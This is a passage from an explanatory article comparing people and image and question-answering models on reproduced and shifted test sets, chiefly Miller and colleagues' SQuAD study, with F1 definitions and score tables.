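No one seems to have published a new comparison of people and current models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Later work has reused the answer key from the human trial, but mainly for the original images. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), for instance, uses the key to sort models' errors into types. It covers the original images and ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, but not ImageNetV2.

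Newer comparisons of people and models use other kinds of images. *LAION-C* (2025) tested both on pictures with artificial distortions that the models had probably never seen in training. People did better than most models on images broken into mosaics or disturbed by digital glitches, but the best models matched or slightly beat people. When the researchers covered parts of the image or changed its brightness, models were usually more accurate than people. *LAION-C* concludes that reaching human-level robustness in classification is no longer the main challenge for the best models.

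That conclusion may not carry over to ImageNetV2, whose images have no added distortion. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes in images predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. The models they tested are now old, and the relationship may differ for models trained on web images, but only a test on natural photographs would show this.

Such a test would need no new human labelling, because the five people's answers and an answer key for both sets already exist. Researchers would run current models on the same 2,000 images. Experts would then judge any answers the key doesn't cover, without knowing which set an image came from or which model gave the answer. Greedy Soups, the best model in Vasudevan and colleagues' comparison, scored 98.6% on the original images. The models' trend predicts that it would score 95.2% on ImageNetV2, but if its accuracy fell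 as much as people's did, it would score about 98%. With around 980 scored images in each set, the margin of error on its drop would be about 1.5 points, small enough to tell these two outcomes apart.

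## The same comparison in reading comprehension

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) compares people and models on four new test sets for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. One uses new passages from Wikipedia, SQuAD's original source. The other three were built the same way from newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. On the new Wikipedia passages, people's scores fell about as much as those of models that had equalled them on the original questions. On the Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, people's scores fell far less than the models' did.

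### SQuAD and the F1 score

SQuAD, released in 2016, consists of short passages with questions, each answered by a word or phrase from the passage. In an example from the newspaper set, a man recalls that his family "could almost field a full baseball team". The question is which sport his family could fill a team in, and the reference answer is "baseball".

Exact match is the share of questions for which an answer is identical to a reference answer. The other usual score, F1, gives partial credit for shared words, ignoring punctuation and articles. If P is the share of the given answer's words that are in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that are in the given one, then

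F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The answer "a full baseball team" would have P = 1/3 and R = 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. It would score zero on exact match. Most questions have several reference answers, and the score uses only the closest one.

### Four new test sets

| Test set | Source | Texts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | The list of 10,000 articles behind SQuAD | 48 | 7,938 |
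| New York Times | Articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

The new Wikipedia set is a reproduced test set in the same sense as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Miller and his co-authors drew its articles at random, left out any already in SQuAD's public parts, and used the text as it stood around June 2016. The SQuAD team gave them much of the original code. They matched passage lengths to SQuAD's in all four sets.

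For each paragraph, one Mechanical Turk worker asked and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered the same questions. The instructions, interface and time per task were the same as for SQuAD, and the pay differed only by inflation. The two small changes were that workers reached the task through a different platform and each handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

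Using one procedure for all four sets lets researchers isolate the effect of the source text. Comparisons between existing datasets usually can't isolate it, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the questions and how. For example, human scores on SQuAD and on NewsQA, another dataset, differ by 10 F1 points.

The models were more than 100 entries to SQuAD's public leaderboard. Teams had to upload their programs to enter, so the researchers could run each one unchanged.

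### The human answers

The crowd workers' answers are a weak measure of what people can do, because the workers didn't know SQuAD's answer style and got no feedback. Miller and colleagues therefore answered questions themselves. Three of the four authors each practised on 500 SQuAD training questions, comparing their answers with the reference answers. They then answered roughly 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set, a public set for checking models before submission.

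The human baseline uses the development set because SQuAD's test questions are secret, while the models' original scores come from the test set. This difference should matter little, since nearly all the models scored about the same on both sets. The three exceptions had trained on the development questions.

The table shows the average losses on each new set, in points:

| Test set | Models, F1 | People, F1 | Models, exact match | People, exact match |
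|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 20.0 | 8.8 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 24.8 | 9.4 |

Each person's F1 loss has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points. The margin on the average of the three people is about 1 point if their errors are independent, and up to 1.8 if they tend to fail on the same questions. The human losses on Wikipedia, Reddit and Amazon are therefore probably real, although the paper's abstract reports "little to no drop" for people in the new domains.

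### Fresh passages from the same source

People lost more than the average model on the new Wikipedia set, but the average model had a much lower score to begin with. Models that started near the human score make a fairer comparison:

| | Original F1 | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
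| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Delphi | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

People lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, and the four models that started within about half a point of them lost 2.3 to 2.7. People therefore follow the models' trend here, whereas on ImageNetV2 they were well above it. By the test used for the image sets, this small drop suggests that the new set is intrinsically harder, and it shows no sign that the models are brittle.

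The human scores are also relevant to adaptive overfitting. Across all the models, each extra F1 point on the original test set came with only 0.92 points on the new Wikipedia set, so the better models lost slightly more. Mild overfitting could produce this pattern, but Miller and colleagues find no evidence of it, because the scores follow a straight line instead of levelling off among the best models. The human loss is a further reason to doubt overfitting, since nobody had selected these three people by repeated testing on SQuAD. However, the margin of error on that loss is too wide to rule out an overfitting effect of about a point.

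One possible cause of the shared loss is that more of the new questions have poor reference answers. The researchers inspected 1,894 Wikipedia questions on which the workers had disagreed, then removed 85 questions and some of the answers to 444 others. Models scored 0.86 points higher on average on the cleaned subset, a gain more than half the size of their 1.5-point loss. People might have gained too, but the researchers report no human scores for the subset.

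For the reproduction of SQuAD, workers wrote new questions about randomly chosen passages, so the researchers also didn't need to pick questions from a pool by noisy measurements of their quality. That kind of selection may have made ImageNetV2 harder. The small loss on Wikipedia fits Engstrom and colleagues' account of ImageNetV2, but supports it only indirectly, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

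### Passages from other sources

The other three sets deliberately change the source, and the new Wikipedia set is their baseline. All four use the same kind of workers and reference answers, so any difference from the baseline scores mainly reflects the change of source.

People's F1 scores were only about 0.2 points lower on Reddit posts than on new Wikipedia passages, and about 0.3 points lower on Amazon reviews. XLNet-123 scored almost the same as people on the new Wikipedia passages, but its score was 7.3 points lower on Reddit and 6.5 points lower on Amazon. On Reddit, its shortfall from a perfect F1 score almost doubled, from 7.8 to 15.1 points.

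People scored 2.6 points higher on the newspaper set than on the new Wikipedia set, and several of the best models also scored slightly higher. People led XLNet-123 by about 2 points on the newspaper set. XLNet did surprisingly badly there, and the researchers could not trace this to unusual characters or punctuation in the articles.

The models' scores again follow a trend. F1 on the original test set explains 97% of the variation on the newspaper set, 91% on Reddit and 89% on Amazon, and the fit on Reddit and Amazon improves on the probit scale. People score well above the trend on all three sets, so much better answers are possible. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' losses can't come entirely from a rise in the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any answerer could achieve.

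### Why the models lose more

Models might lose points because the Reddit and Amazon test sets contain more of the kinds of questions that models already answer less accurately. To test this, the researchers sorted questions by answer type, such as a person or a number, and by how much the question's grammar differs from that of the sentence containing the answer. They then calculated how each model would score if the mix of questions changed but its accuracy on each kind did not.

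On the Reddit data, the average model lost 14.0 F1 points. The change in answer types predicts a loss of only 2 to 3 points, and the change in grammar predicts a loss of 1.9. Differences in passage length don't explain the drop either.

The researchers also labelled 192 questions from each set by the reasoning they require. Matching the question's wording to the passage's took world knowledge in 8.3% of the original questions, 20.3% of the Reddit questions and 18.8% of the Amazon ones, but the change in reasoning types explains almost none of the models' losses. The categories are coarse, so a Reddit question could be harder than a Wikipedia question in the same category. To explain those losses, though, the extra difficulty would have to affect models much more than people.

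More varied training may have helped one model, Delphi, which had trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. Its score was about two-fifths of the way from XLNet-123's to the human score on Reddit, and about a third of the way on Amazon. If the training caused this improvement, part of the usual loss occurs simply because the text differs from the training passages. However, several other models with similarly broad training showed little or no improvement.

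Faulty questions don't seem to be the cause on the Amazon set. When the researchers cleaned it the same way as the Wikipedia set, the models' average score fell by 0.09 points.

### Scores that depend on wording

The results don't carry over directly to images, partly because F1 measures agreement with other people's wording. The three researchers may have shared some habits with the crowd workers who wrote the reference answers, such as how much detail to include. If those habits change with the source of the passage, a person may adjust without noticing, while a model trained on Wikipedia answers would still answer in the old style and lose points even if it understood the passage.

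On Reddit, people's exact-match score fell by 8.8 points, three times as much as their F1. They often chose roughly the right words but not exactly the same ones as the workers. The difference was more extreme for XLNet on the newspaper set, where its exact-match score fell from 89.9% to 50.9% but its F1 fell by only 10.7 points. This suggests that it often found the right part of the passage but selected a few words too many or too few.

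The published scores don't show how much of the models' drop in score comes from misunderstanding and how much from the wording of their answers. A review that accepted any valid answer, as the human trial on ImageNet did, would separate the two.

The human sample is also small and not independent of the study. The three people helped write the paper reporting their results, as did the labelers in the ImageNet trial, and they could usually tell a product review from an encyclopedia article. Both facts make it harder to rule out that they took more care on some sets than on others. However, they practiced only on original SQuAD questions, which should have helped them most on the original set.

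The changes in the source of the text are also much larger than the change from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. People's small losses on Reddit and Amazon are therefore evidence that they cope better than these models with new kinds of text. But on the new Wikipedia set, people lost as much as comparable models, so the results don't show that people keep their accuracy whenever someone rebuilds a test set by its original method.

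### Testing current language models

The leaderboard entries date from 2016 to early 2020 at the latest, so their losses are weak evidence about current language models. Those models were trained on far more varied text, probably including many Reddit posts and product reviews. Their training text may also include the test questions, which have been public since 2020 and are available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models.

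A fair test would also need to control the form of the answers. If a chatbot is asked how many children Robert F. Kennedy had and replies "Robert F. Kennedy had 11 kids" instead of "11", its correct answer gets an F1 of only 29.
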